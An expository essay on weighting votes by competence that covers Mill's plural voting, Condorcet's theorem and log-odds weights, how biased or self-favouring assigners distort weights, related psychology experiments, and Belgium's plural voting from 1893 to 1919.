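# Weighting votes by competence, and the risk that those who set the weights favour themselves

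## Weighted voting and the weight that competence earns

Weighted voting is any method of group decision-making that counts some people's votes more than others'. The weights can depend on almost anything, though in companies they usually depend on shareholdings. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) describes how each digital token carries one vote in most decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies that run largely on computer code. A separate tradition ties weight to competence, meaning the probability that a person picks the correct option on a given kind of question. When everyone has at least one vote and some people have more, this is called plural voting. Epistocracy is the wider term for any system that gives political power in proportion to knowledge or competence.

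Weighting votes by competence requires someone to choose and apply a criterion, which is something observable, such as a degree or a test score, that earns a person extra weight. The person, group or procedure that does this is the assigner. The people involved have their own opinions and interests, and they may deliberately or unknowingly give extra weight to people who share them. How much this self-favouring assignment matters depends partly on how good the case for unequal votes is. That case rests on a political argument from Victorian England and on a piece of probability theory.

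### Mill's scale of votes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the political argument for weighted voting in *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform*, a pamphlet of 1859 reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIX* (1977). Parliament was preparing to widen the franchise, and Mill agreed with the radicals on the main point, that every adult would vote in a perfect system. He argued that people without a voice tend to have their interests put behind those of people who have one, and that taking part in politics educates people. But he disagreed with the radicals' view that everyone has an equal claim to control his own government. Mill replied that a voter controls other people's government as much as his own, and that nobody has a right to power over others. He thought such power should go with fitness to use it, so he proposed a scale that gave more votes to people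 he considered more fit.

| Voter | Votes |
|---|---|
| Unskilled labourer | 1 |
| Skilled labourer | 2 |
| Foreman or superintendent | 3 |
| Farmer, manufacturer or trader | 3 or 4 |
| Lawyer, physician, clergyman, "literary man", artist, public official | 5 or 6 |
| University graduate or elected member of a learned society | at least 5 or 6 |

Mill's scale is a guess at how much knowledge and mental training each kind of work demands. It puts the "literary man" in the top rank, to which Mill himself belonged. That is no evidence of bad faith, since someone who has spent his life among books will sincerely think that books fit people to govern. A person who sets the weights can therefore favour his own kind without noticing.

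Mill saw the danger of a privileged class and built in protections against it. He rejected property as a criterion because the inference from wealth to education often fails and always offends the people it counts against. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he added that accident does more than merit to raise men in the world, and that no amount of study can guarantee a poor man a matching rise in station. He thought that tying votes to money would discredit weighted voting itself. But he allowed property as a temporary makeshift, and would have let people of means who already had a vote in each of two constituencies keep both until a truer test of education was available.

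Mill wanted to measure education, but with no trustworthy national examination he fell back on occupation. He argued that an employer "must labour with his head" and that a banker has more complicated interests to manage than a tradesman. To stop people from nominally taking up an occupation to gain votes, he would have required them to practise it for about three years. Employers, bankers and merchants are also the people with money, so weighting votes by occupation brings back much of the property criterion.

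Mill wrote that it would be unjust to grant extra votes on general presumptions about a profession and then deny them to a labourer with direct proof of his knowledge. He therefore proposed an examination, which he thought an absolutely necessary part of the plan. Anyone could sit it, however poor, and passing could earn them any number of votes up to the maximum. He more or less took the examiners' impartiality for granted, and named as models the examinations that Oxford and Cambridge had recently set up.

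The extra votes were also to be capped so that the educated could never outvote the rest of the community combined. The votes were meant to protect the educated from the class legislation of the uneducated without letting them "practise class legislation on their own account". If each member of a favoured class has six votes and everyone else has one, the class has a majority once it makes up more than one seventh of the electorate. In a country where a third of the voters have degrees, the cap would limit each graduate to fewer than two votes.

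Parish vestries and elections of poor-law guardians already used plural votes, but the proposal to use them for Parliament failed. Mill reported in his *Autobiography* (in the chapter *General View Of The Remainder Of My Life*) that it had "found favour with nobody", since the people who wanted unequal votes wanted them to favour property. He also conceded that without a national education system to define and certify grades of knowledge, the plan would face strong and possibly conclusive objections, and that with such a system it might be unnecessary. Many commentators think he meant plural voting as a stopgap on the way to universal suffrage. Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, argues that he meant it to last and wavered only some years later. Mill's 1861 text supports Miller. In it, he calls equal voting wrong in principle because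 a constitution that gives ignorance as much power as knowledge teaches its citizens something false.

### What a vote carries

Mill's argument depends on treating a vote as a judgement. He wanted people to see the suffrage as "a matter of judgment, not of inclination", a trust to exercise for the public good. He thought that when two people disagree about a joint concern, it is reasonable to give more weight to the one who knows more, but that if the matter concerns only one of them, that person may follow his own opinion however much wiser the other is.

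A vote can express both a judgement about which option is correct and a claim to have the voter's interests taken into account, and a ballot does not separate the two. Turner, in *What justifies electoral voice?*, uses this distinction to solve a puzzle in Mill. If votes exist to produce good policy, and each opinion should count at its worth, then some opinions are worth nothing, and those of people who are reliably mistaken are worth less than nothing. It is then unclear why those people should have even one vote. Turner imagines emailing the manager of Manchester United with advice on team selection; he could hardly complain if the manager ignored it. Yet Mill called it a personal injustice to withhold the vote. Turner's answer is that Mill had two justifications for the vote in mind. A vote influences policy, and competence matters for that purpose. A vote also informs the legislature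 of a person's needs and perspective, on which that person is the best authority. On this reading, everyone should have one vote, and those who know more should have additional votes.

Competence weights make sense only for the judgement that a vote expresses. Competence is the probability of being correct, so it applies only to questions that have the same correct answer for everyone. "Which of these two bus routes will carry more passengers?" has such an answer, whereas two residents can give opposite answers to "Which route suits you?" and both be right. Suppose a town gives its engineers five votes each on the bus route, on the grounds that they forecast traffic better, and most of the engineers live in the north. The extra votes give more weight both to their forecast and to their wish for a northern route.

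The distinction is not entirely sharp. As Turner points out, people can be wrong about which policy would serve their own interests. Mill would have denied the vote to anyone who could not read, write and do arithmetic, partly because he doubted that such people could pursue their interests intelligently. He also excluded people who paid no tax or lived on parish relief, so his "every adult" had exceptions. And a single vote gives its holder only modest protection if others can outvote it six to one.

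Later theorists draw the same distinction in more technical terms. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, separates collective decision-making, where people share an objective but disagree about how to reach it, from social choice, where they have competing preferences and look for a fair way to combine them. Strnad distinguishes aggregating information from aggregating preferences. The mathematics of competence weights applies only where people share an objective, and Mulligan admits that how much of politics meets this condition is an open question.

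### Condorcet's theorem and the log-odds weight

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that decide between two options by simple majority. Suppose that one option is correct, that every member wants to find it, that each picks it with the same probability *p* above one half, and that they err independently of each other. Then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. Mulligan calculates that with *p* = 0.6, eleven jurors reach the correct verdict 75% of the time, 23 jurors 84% of the time and 101 jurors 98% of the time. If *p* is below one half, larger groups are more likely to be wrong, and a very large group is almost sure to be. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the main metaphysical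 assumption here is the existence of an objectively correct option. They also reject the limit as a description of real electorates, because the idea that huge groups are infallible is untenable even as an approximation.

Defenders of equal voting often appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. Mulligan objects that the theorem in this form assumes everyone has the same probability *p* of being right, which epistocrats deny. When voters differ in competence, one person, one vote is in general no longer the best rule, as he shows with a medical example.

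Jones is ill and must choose between two treatments. One will save his life and the other will kill him. He consults four interns, each of whom is right with probability 0.60, and a specialist who is right with probability 0.75. If he counts the five opinions equally, he survives with probability 73.4%. If he follows only the specialist, he survives with probability 75%. His best rule is to follow the specialist unless all four interns disagree with her. He then survives if the specialist is right and at least one intern agrees, which has probability 0.75 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 0.731, or if she is wrong and all four interns are right, which has probability 0.25 × 0.6⁴ = 0.032. The total is 76.3%.

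The rule comes out of a formula. Give a person of competence *p* the weight

*w* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the person is right, then add up the weights on each side and choose the heavier. This is the log-odds weight. An intern gets 0.405 and the specialist 1.099, so she is worth about 2.7 interns. With one intern on her side (1.50 in all) she outweighs the other three (1.22). Alone, she loses to all four (1.62).

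The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Before anyone speaks, the odds between treatments A and B are even. A recommendation of A from someone of competence *p* multiplies the odds on A by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 3 for the specialist and 1.5 for an intern. A recommendation of B divides them by the same number. If the specialist backs A and all four interns back B, the odds on A are 3 ÷ 1.5⁴, or about 0.59 to 1, so the probability that B is the better treatment is about 63%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplying and dividing into adding and subtracting, which is how a weighted vote combines recommendations.

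Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the theorem with its two assumptions, independent errors and even odds beforehand. The second is easy to drop, because if one option starts out more likely, everybody keeps the same weight and the less likely option needs more than half of the total weight to win. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) adds the decision maker's own preferences to the same framework and sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, following the expert, a weighted majority, or a majority tilted towards one side.

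A person's log-odds weight depends only on that person's competence, not on the size of the group or the skill of the other members, which Shapley and Grofman rightly call counterintuitive. The person's power, however, does depend on the other members. In a group of three people with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the most competent member outweighs the other two together, so the optimal rule lets that person decide alone. If the least competent member's competence rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the optimal rule becomes a simple majority of the three.

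Mill's ceiling forbids the larger-scale equivalent of letting one person decide alone, so it conflicts with the formula. The formula maximises the chance of a correct decision by a group whose members all want the same thing, so it includes no protection against people who use their weight to benefit themselves. Anyone who wants that protection has to add it separately, and doing so will sometimes make the group's decisions less accurate.

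The assumption of independence is much harder to drop than the assumption of even odds. Suppose that the four interns trained under the same teacher and always return the same answer. Their combined weight of 1.62 now beats the specialist's 1.10 whenever they disagree with her. Jones is in effect following a single intern, and his chance of survival drops to 60%, well below what it would be if he followed the specialist alone. This is shared error, the tendency of people to be wrong on the same questions more often than chance would produce, and it is probably common among people with the same schooling. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters who err together into blocs and weighting each bloc as one voter. They also construct a case that no weights can handle, in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. A unanimous vote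 is then always mistaken, so the best rule is to follow the majority when the group splits and to do the opposite when it agrees.

### Zero and negative weights

A voter with a competence of exactly one half gets a log-odds weight of zero, because their vote is no more informative than a coin toss and counting it would only add noise. Below one half, the weight is negative. Someone who is right a quarter of the time gets −1.10. If whoever counts the votes reverses this person's vote, it is as useful as the vote of someone who is right three quarters of the time.

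Mulligan illustrates this with seven voters whose competences are 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90. Their log-odds weights are −1.10 for each of the two worst voters, zero for the two at 0.50, 1.10 for each of the two at 0.75 and 2.20 for the best. In eleven simulated elections, the simple majority result was correct six times and the log-odds result was correct every time. But eleven elections is a small sample, and the best voter happened to make no mistakes in it. A fairer comparison is the exact probability of a correct result, calculated from the same competences with ties broken by a coin toss. It is about 64% for equal votes, 90% for following the best voter and 93% for the log-odds weights. Ignoring the two worst voters instead of reversing their votes lowers the 93% to 90%.

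A negative weight reverses a person's vote. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, study how the chairs of an academic conference should weight its reviewers, and they point out that negative weights are sensible for instruments, because a remote sensor can drift so far from its calibration that it is reliably wrong. They hope that reviewers and jurors are not like that, and they mention the alternative of rounding negative weights up to zero. The objections to negative weights are stronger for citizens. A voter who learned that the authorities were reversing her ballot would start voting for the side she opposes. Her ballot also carries a claim about her interests, so reversing it would report to the legislature the opposite of what she needs.

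Mulligan presents the log-odds rule as a vindication of Mill's plural voting, because one can rescale the weights until the least able voter has exactly one vote and everybody else has one or more. This works only if everyone's competence is above one half, which puts some strain on his reading of Mill. A voter at one half has a weight of zero, and no multiplication can turn that into one vote. A voter below one half has a negative weight, and multiplying to make it positive would make the positive weights negative. If some citizens really are no better than coin-tossers on political questions, the formula gives them no positive weight, and Mill has to defend their one vote on the other ground, as a claim.

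### Competences that nobody observes

The gain from weighting votes can be small. Jones gets 1.3 percentage points over simply trusting the specialist. Shapley and Grofman think that simple majority may often come close to the optimum, especially in large groups, and Abramowitz and colleagues cite recent work that finds the same for some distributions of competence above one half. When many members fall below one half, equal votes do much worse, as they did with the seven voters. Mulligan does not argue that any country should adopt his scheme, and admits that he has no idea whether it would bring better results.

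In a small group, the weights can also be somewhat inaccurate without changing the voting rule. Jones need not know that the specialist's competence is 0.75. Any estimate between about 0.70 and 0.83 gives him the same rule, because she still outweighs two interns but not four. If he rates her higher than that, he always follows her vote and loses the 1.3 points. If he thinks she is only slightly better than an intern, he ends up using a simple majority and loses 2.9 points.

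Mill's scale, which gives a lawyer six votes to a labourer's one, shows how uncertain the weights become when competences are guessed. If votes are weighted by log-odds, six to one would be correct if the labourer were right 55% of the time and the lawyer 77%. If the labourer is right 60% of the time, the lawyer has to be right 92% of the time to deserve the same six votes. If the labourer is right 60% of the time and the lawyer 65%, the lawyer deserves about one and a half votes. Mill had no way of measuring how often either was right.

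In the story of Jones, the competences are given. In practice they are not, and Abramowitz and colleagues call the assumption that anyone knows them exactly "highly unrealistic". A competence is a probability, so nobody can observe it directly. At best one sees a record of right and wrong answers, and on most political questions no one ever announces which answers were right. Shapley and Grofman suggest using track records where they exist, or letting the experts evaluate each other. They would even accept defining "correct" as the choice of an infinitely large majority, which would make competence a matter of agreeing with most people. Whichever method a group adopts, somebody has to choose it and somebody has to estimate each person's *p*. The estimate is only as good as the person making it, whose own competence nobody has observed either.

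## How an assigner's bias turns into voting weight

An assigner who has no list of correct answers can still estimate voters' competence by comparing their answers with his own. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) models an assigner who does this. He never learns the truth, so he treats his own opinion as correct and a voter's rate of agreement with him as that voter's competence. A conference chair does something similar when she reads a few submissions herself and then trusts the referees who reached the same verdicts.

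### Judging voters by agreement

Let *a* be the assigner's competence and *p* the voter's. With two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, this happens with probability

*q* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

The assigner mistakes *q* for *p*, so he gives the voter a weight of ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) instead of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Rearranging the formula gives *q* − ½ = (2*a* − 1)(*p* − ½). An imperfect assigner sees every voter as closer to a coin-tosser than they are. If he is right 60% of the time, he shrinks each voter's distance from one half to a fifth of its true size, so a voter of competence 0.9 appears to have competence 0.58, and a voter of 0.6 appears to have 0.52. The better voter still looks better as long as *a* is above one half. If *a* equals one half, all voters look the same, and if it is lower, the order reverses.

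Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not affect the result, because only the ratios between weights matter. But the shrinkage is slightly uneven. Log-odds climb steeply as competence nears 1, so the ablest voters lose the most. Abramowitz and Mattei show how little this can matter with five experts whose competences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The optimal weights are 0.41 for each of the three weakest, 0.85 for the fourth and 2.20 for the best. The best expert outweighs the others combined, so she decides alone and the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under equal weights. An assigner of competence 0.6 assigns weights of 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, so the best expert now loses if the other four unite against her. The group is still right 89.8% of the time. The assigner is no better than the weakest experts, yet he achieves nearly all the gain from weighting.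 He would need a competence above 0.962, higher than any of the experts', to arrive at the optimal rule himself.

Jones, the patient with four interns and a specialist to consult, would do better still. If he weights them by how often they have agreed with his own amateur diagnoses, the specialist gets between 2.5 and 2.7 times the weight of an intern. This holds however poor Jones's diagnoses are, as long as they beat a coin toss, and the weights are accurate enough to give him the best possible voting rule.

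These results assume that the assigner knows the agreement rates exactly, but a weak assigner needs a long record to learn them. If Jones is right 60% of the time, he agrees with the specialist in 55% of cases and with an intern in 52%. He would need about 2,000 cases before that gap reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Someone who knew the correct diagnoses would compare the specialist's 75% accuracy with the intern's 60% and would need fewer than 80 cases.

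Much of the distortion comes from overconfidence. An assigner who knew he was right only 60% of the time could infer a competence of 0.75 from an agreement rate of 55%. Averaging the scores of several assigners can also help, under conditions that real assigners may not meet. Neither remedy helps much if the assigner is worse than chance and does not know it. In the five-expert example, an assigner of competence 0.4 gives every expert the same weight as before with the sign reversed, and the group is right about 10% of the time.

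The assigner discussed so far makes mistakes but favours no one. The formula gives two equally competent voters the same weight, whatever their schooling, party or friends. This assumes that voters' errors are independent, and Abramowitz and Mattei leave correlated votes to later work.

### When voters share the assigner's mistakes

Suppose instead that a voter tends to be wrong on the same questions as the assigner. Statisticians measure this with a covariance, which here is the probability that both are right minus the product *ap* that independence would give. Call it *c*. If both people's overall competence stays the same, every extra case in which both are right comes with an extra case in which both are wrong. The agreement rate therefore rises by twice the covariance:

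*q* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) + 2*c*.

The extra agreement tells the assigner nothing about the voter's competence, but he counts all of it as competence.

Suppose an assigner is right 70% of the time and there are three voters. Two are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the assigner's. The third is right 60% of the time and went to the same school as the assigner, and the covariance between their errors is 0.12. The figures below compare each voter's answers with the assigner's over 100 questions.

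| | Each strong voter | Weak voter |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 54 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 24 |
| Only the assigner right | 14 | 16 |
| Only the voter right | 24 | 6 |
| **Agreement** | **62** | **78** |

On the 70 questions the assigner answers correctly, the voters look almost equally good. Nearly all the difference between their scores comes from the 30 he gets wrong. A strong voter corrects him on 24 of those, which he counts as errors, while the weak voter repeats his mistake on 24, which he counts as successes.

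The assigner gives each strong voter a weight of about 0.49 and the weak voter about 1.27. The weak voter therefore outweighs the other two combined and decides every question alone. If the three voters err independently of each other, correct weights would produce simple majority rule, and the group would be right 83.2% of the time. With the assigner's weights, it is right 60% of the time, less than the 70% he would achieve by deciding every question himself.

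Less shared error than this is enough to mislead him. A covariance of 0.04 (a correlation of about 0.18) already makes the weak voter look as able as the strong ones. This does no harm at first, because any two voters still outweigh the third. Once the covariance passes about 0.093 (a correlation of roughly 0.42), the weak voter's weight exceeds the sum of the other two, and accuracy drops at once from 83.2% to 60%. An organisation could therefore watch its weights drift for years with no effect on its decisions before a large effect appears.

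In a larger group, the assigner's bias can do harm even if no single voter dominates. Suppose a committee has four strong voters and three weak ones, where each weak voter shares the assigner's errors to the same degree as before and the members otherwise vote independently. The committee is right 85.9% of the time with equal votes, but only 72.0% of the time when votes are weighted by agreement with the assigner, which is barely better than the assigner alone. The weighted committee loses most of its ability to correct him. When he is wrong, it is right only 26% of the time, compared with 63% under equal votes.

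The voters best placed to correct the assigner get the lowest weights. A voter who is right 80% of the time, including on every question the assigner gets wrong, would agree with him exactly half the time and so receive a weight of zero.

An assigner who knew his own competence could tell that a voter shared his errors if the two agreed more often than he was right. If errors are independent, even a perfect voter agrees with an assigner of competence 0.7 only 70% of the time, so an agreement rate of 78% is possible only if the two share errors. But if that assigner believes he is right 90% of the time, he will find nothing odd in 78%, so shared errors most mislead assigners who overrate themselves.

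### What correct weights are worth

If the damage can be this large, the gain from weighting has to be large enough to justify the risk. The gain depends mainly on how much competence varies. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives an example with two voters who are each right with probability 0.9 and three who are each right with probability 0.6. Equal votes give the right answer 87.7% of the time, following one of the best voters 90.0%, and a suitable weighted majority 92.7%. The weighted majority does better than a single expert because the three weaker voters break the tie when the two experts disagree.

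A gain of five points requires a wide gap in ability. Abramowitz and Mattei report that *One Person, One Weight* (Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi, 2022) found optimal weights not much better than equal ones when competences follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its ends cut off. The size of the gain depends on the variance. For example, five voters with competences of 0.65, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55 are right 68.3% of the time by simple majority and 68.8% with perfect weights. An assigner can therefore add at most half a percentage point, but would lose about 13 points by mistakenly letting the weakest voter decide alone.

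Weighting helps least when voters are close in competence, and such voters are also the hardest to rank. An assigner who is right 70% of the time agrees with an independent voter who is right 65% of the time in 56% of cases, and with one who is right 55% of the time in 52%. A covariance of 0.02 between the assigner and the weaker voter, which is a correlation of less than 0.1, makes the two voters look equally competent. Any higher covariance makes the weaker voter look more competent.

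Equal votes don't guarantee a correct decision either. Romaniega Sancho argues that people invoke Condorcet's theorem too freely. He supposes that nobody has evidence about the voters' competences, and represents this ignorance by probability distributions centred on one half. He then proves that there is zero probability of getting an electorate whose simple majority becomes virtually certain to be right as the number of voters grows. He proposes weighting votes instead, with weights that rise with competence but stay between one and a fixed ceiling. He concludes that a weighted majority can approach certainty for almost any electorate, even if there is random error in measuring the weights.

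That probably does not carry over to a biased assigner. Random errors in the weights tend to cancel out in a large electorate, because some people get too much weight and others too little. A biased assigner gives too much weight to one identifiable group, whose members then tend to be wrong together, and adding more of them does not help.

A ceiling like Mill's limits the harm from an honest but mistaken assigner as well as from a selfish class. In the three-voter example, a rule that nobody may have twice the weight of anybody else would have left the decision with the majority and kept accuracy at 83.2%, however badly the assigner misjudged his old schoolfellow. The same rule would have lost Jones 2.9 points, which is small compared with the 23-point loss it guards against.

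### Criteria that fit the favourite

The assigner in the model follows a fixed procedure, but real assigners usually also choose what to measure, so their preferences can influence the weights in another way. Uhlmann and Cohen studied this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), a set of experiments on hiring. In one experiment, participants assessed a male or female candidate for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. They described the man and the woman as having much the same strengths, but rated a quality as more important for the job when the male candidate had it. They did not do the same for the woman. Participants who adjusted the criteria in this way also tended to think themselves more objective.

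If favouritism works this way, it is hard to catch, because the assigner says nothing false about anybody. But the experiments used small samples, and the main result has not held up. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated the police chief study with a large sample and a preregistered analysis plan. They added material from a 2007 follow-up in which Uhlmann and Cohen had led participants to feel objective. Uhlmann took part in the re-test, so the team calls it only semi-independent, but his involvement if anything makes the negative result more convincing.

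Male participants now favoured the female candidate, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and female participants had no consistent preference. The candidate's sex had no overall effect on the criteria, but participants who considered themselves especially objective did adjust them in favour of the woman. Tierney and colleagues found some support for two explanations: people who have taken part in many studies guess the purpose and overcorrect, and people who reject sexism lean towards women. One finding fits the older account, namely that men whose self-image the experimenters had threatened were less favourable to the female candidate than men whose self-image they had bolstered.

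The re-test removes most of the evidence that people adjust criteria to favour men. It leaves some support for the general claim that people adjust criteria to suit whomever they favour, but that support is weaker because the effect appeared only among participants who described themselves as objective. The re-test also suggests that nobody can infer an assigner's bias from his demographic group. Someone who audited those male evaluators for bias against women would have been looking for the opposite of the bias they showed.

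Many experts would have made the same mistake, even though the question was within their field. Before releasing the results, the team asked independent scientists to predict them, and 184 of the 194 forecasters expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. An assigner drawn at random from the 194 would almost certainly have rated the ten who got the direction right as less competent. One question is a poor test of competence, and across all the effects in the study, the forecasters' individual predictions had a small positive association with the results. But the ten dissenters were worth hearing on this question, and judging competence by agreement would have reduced the weight of their votes.

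Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found in *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989) that people rate themselves above average mostly on traits with several possible meanings. Each person picks the meaning that suits them, so a tidy planner and a gifted speaker can both sincerely consider themselves good leaders. Traits with a narrow meaning, such as punctuality, leave less room for this. "Politically competent" is a very broad term. An economist can take it to mean understanding inflation, and a nurse can take it to mean knowing what happens on a ward at night.

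Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed the second line of research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Experimenters gave pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each participant predicted what a real judge would award and named a fair settlement. Plaintiffs gave higher figures than defendants on both, even though accurate predictions earned them money. Roles were assigned at random, so the difference came from having a stake in the result rather than from opinions the participants already held.

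### Beliefs and wishes

It matters whether an assigner favours his own side because he wants it to win or because he believes it is right. Tierney and colleagues also describe an experiment on this by their co-author Charles Ebersole. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about studies that used different methods and reached different conclusions about whether home care or day care is better for children. Participants tended to find fault with the method whose result contradicted what they already believed.

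People who believed that home care was better but used day care, or planned to, were the informative cases, because they had good reason to hope that the evidence would favour day care. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross found in 2011 that such people favoured the conclusion they hoped was true, but in Ebersole's larger sample they favoured the one they already believed. Actual parents behaved no differently from prospective ones, although they had more to justify.

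This is hard to reconcile with the lawsuit experiments, where a stake alone shifted people's judgement. Perhaps wishes influence people more when they have no prior opinion, as with an unfamiliar accident, than when they have held one for years. Most assigners have long-held opinions. A professor choosing criteria for political competence has decades of opinions about politics, and can conclude that competent people share them without any selfish motive.

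Much like the assigner in the model, the participants in Ebersole's study took a method's agreement with their own view as a sign of its quality. Tierney and colleagues note that this is arguably compatible with Bayesian reasoning. The five-expert example supports them, since a person who is right more often than not has good reason to trust those who agree with him. He goes wrong when they agree with him for some reason other than the truth, and the two cases feel the same to him.

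### Fixing the criteria first

The obvious remedy is to make assigners settle the criteria before they know whom the criteria will favour. Some evidence supports this. In another of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidate's sex. The 2020 re-test drew on different experiments, so it neither confirms nor refutes that result, but it raises the question of whether there was a reliable bias to remove. Ebersole asked some participants to say which research method was more valid before they saw each method's findings. Tierney and colleagues say in one place that this eliminated the bias towards prior beliefs and in another that it weakened it. In the lawsuit experiments, the gap between plaintiffs and defendants was smaller when participants read the file before learning which side they were on.

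Committing to a criterion before seeing anyone's results makes it harder for an assigner to favour a friend. Suppose there are five equally defensible criteria, unrelated to competence and to each other, and the assigner's friend has an even chance of meeting each. If the assigner picks one in advance, his friend benefits half the time. If he picks after seeing everyone's results, his friend can benefit 97% of the time. He can do this unintentionally, just by finding a criterion that his friend meets slightly more persuasive than the rest.

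Early commitment works by keeping the assigner ignorant of who will gain, but in politics he rarely is. A committee of graduates that gives extra votes to graduates knows who will gain, even if it has not seen a single name. Mill did not need a list of electors to know who would gain when he put the "literary man" in his top rank. Job applicants can withhold their names, but an electorate's degrees and occupations are public knowledge.

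Committing to a formula in advance also does nothing about shared error. The assigner in the three-voter example could publish his formula years ahead, promise to apply it without exceptions and have strangers do the arithmetic. The weak voter would still agree with him 78% of the time and still have enough weight to decide every vote alone. The bias lies in the answers the assigner uses as his standard, which he believed before he fixed any rule.

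A vague criterion gives the assigner more room for bias when he applies it, because somebody has to decide who has, say, "sound judgement". A narrower criterion such as "passed the statistics paper" can be precise but measure the wrong thing. It is also hard to commit to criteria in advance more than once. After the first round, the assigner has seen who did well, so even when he revises the criteria sensibly, he knows who would benefit from each change.

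### Deliberate and unwitting favouritism

An assigner who rigs the weights may produce the same ones as an assigner who sincerely trusts people like himself. The two cases need different remedies because only the first assigner knows the weights are wrong.

The usual safeguards against corruption work on an assigner who deliberately favours himself. The organisation can make him publish his reasons, bar him from weighting his allies or punish him if he is caught. These measures do much less about a sincere assigner, who breaks no rule. Even with a bonus for every correct decision, he would still give the weak voter a weight of 1.27, because he believes that this voter is right 78% of the time. Rules on conflicts of interest also miss him if he shares a teacher or a textbook with his favourites but has no financial tie to them.

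A sincere assigner might change his mind if he were shown results on questions whose answers he cannot dispute. If he saw that his favourite got 60 of 100 questions right and the others got 80, he would have to revise the weights or stop claiming that they track competence. An assigner who deliberately favours himself would be more likely to object to the questions. An assigner's reaction to unwelcome results is therefore some evidence of whether his bias is sincere or deliberate, but not proof, since a sincere assigner can also have good reasons to think a test is bad.

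A deliberately biased assigner can do more damage per decision, because he can choose the weights that suit him best without waiting for agreement rates to produce them. An unwittingly biased assigner may well be more common, if Ebersole's finding about beliefs applies to people who set voting weights, which none of these studies tested. He is also harder to remove, because his colleagues probably chose him for seeming competent, and if they share his errors, he will have seemed more competent than he is.

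## Education, property and literacy as criteria in real electorates

Belgium, Britain and the American South have all used education, property or literacy to decide how much a person's vote counted. In each case, most of the people who chose the criteria met them. The rent-seeking argument against weighted voting is that such people could use their greater political power to take wealth from others instead of producing more of it. Landa and Pevnick (2025), in *Political Meritocracy and Democracy*, ask what would stop educated people from using extra votes to pass policies that mainly benefit themselves. They add that much of the literature on weighted voting ignores the problem.

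Suppose 100 people vote on a tax, and 25 of them have four votes each while the rest have one. The 25 hold 100 of the 175 votes, so they can tax everyone £10 and share the proceeds among themselves. Even if half the money is wasted, each of them pays £10 and receives £20. With equal votes, the proposal would lose by 75 to 25. The 25 may well be more competent than everyone else, but that only makes them better at spotting the opportunity. The argument holds only if they share an interest and have enough votes to change the result.

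### Belgium, 1893 to 1919

Before 1893, only men who paid enough tax could vote in Belgium. According to WorldGenWeb's *Party Politics in Belgium*, there were 136,775 of them in 1892, out of a population of six and a half million. In 1893, during a general strike for a wider franchise, the Parliament that these taxpayers had elected gave the vote to all men. The Electoral Reform Society's *Why did Belgium adopt proportional representation?* describes the result as a compromise, because some men received one or two extra votes. A history by the Belgian Senate lists the grounds for these extra votes in Senate elections.

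| Ground | Extra votes |
|---|---|
| Father of a family, aged 35 or over, in a home that carried at least 5 francs of personal tax | 1 |
| Man aged 25 or over with real estate worth at least 2,000 francs, or at least 100 francs a year from investments | 1 |
| Man with a recognised educational qualification or a senior public post | up to 2 |

Nobody could have more than three votes. Officials had little to judge, since a tax record, a title deed or a diploma settled most cases. The law also treated degrees from private and public universities alike. Those who set the weights could therefore favour themselves mainly through their choice of grounds, and two of the three grounds in the table rewarded family and property.

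The new law created 1,354,891 electors with 2,085,605 votes between them, so about 35% of all votes were extra ones. WorldGenWeb's figures for 1900 give the same proportion. These totals don't show how many men had two votes and how many had three. If all the men with extra votes had three, there were about 365,000 of them, or 27% of the electorate, and they held 53% of the votes. If they all had two, there were about 731,000, or 54% of the electorate, and they held 70% of the votes. In either case they could outvote everyone else combined, which Mill's ceiling was meant to prevent the educated from doing.

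The effect on seats is harder to establish. At the first election under the new rules, in autumn 1894, the Catholic party won 104 of the 152 seats, Labour 28 and the Liberals 20. The Electoral Reform Society credits the Catholics with 56.4% of the vote, but the shares it lists add up to 112.7%, so they cannot all be right. The Liberals won fewer seats than Labour despite a much larger listed share of the vote. Plural votes alone do not explain this, because Belgium still elected members by majority in each district, which disadvantages a party whose supporters are spread thinly.

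The ballot was secret, so there is no record of how the men with one vote voted, but the totals show how much the extra votes could have mattered. If support for the Catholics was 20 points higher among the favoured men than among the others, the extra votes raised the Catholic share by three to five points. That could decide close districts but would not by itself produce two thirds of the seats. The Catholics lost their majority in 1919, in Belgium's first election without plural votes. The First World War had intervened, so the end of plural voting was not the only possible cause.

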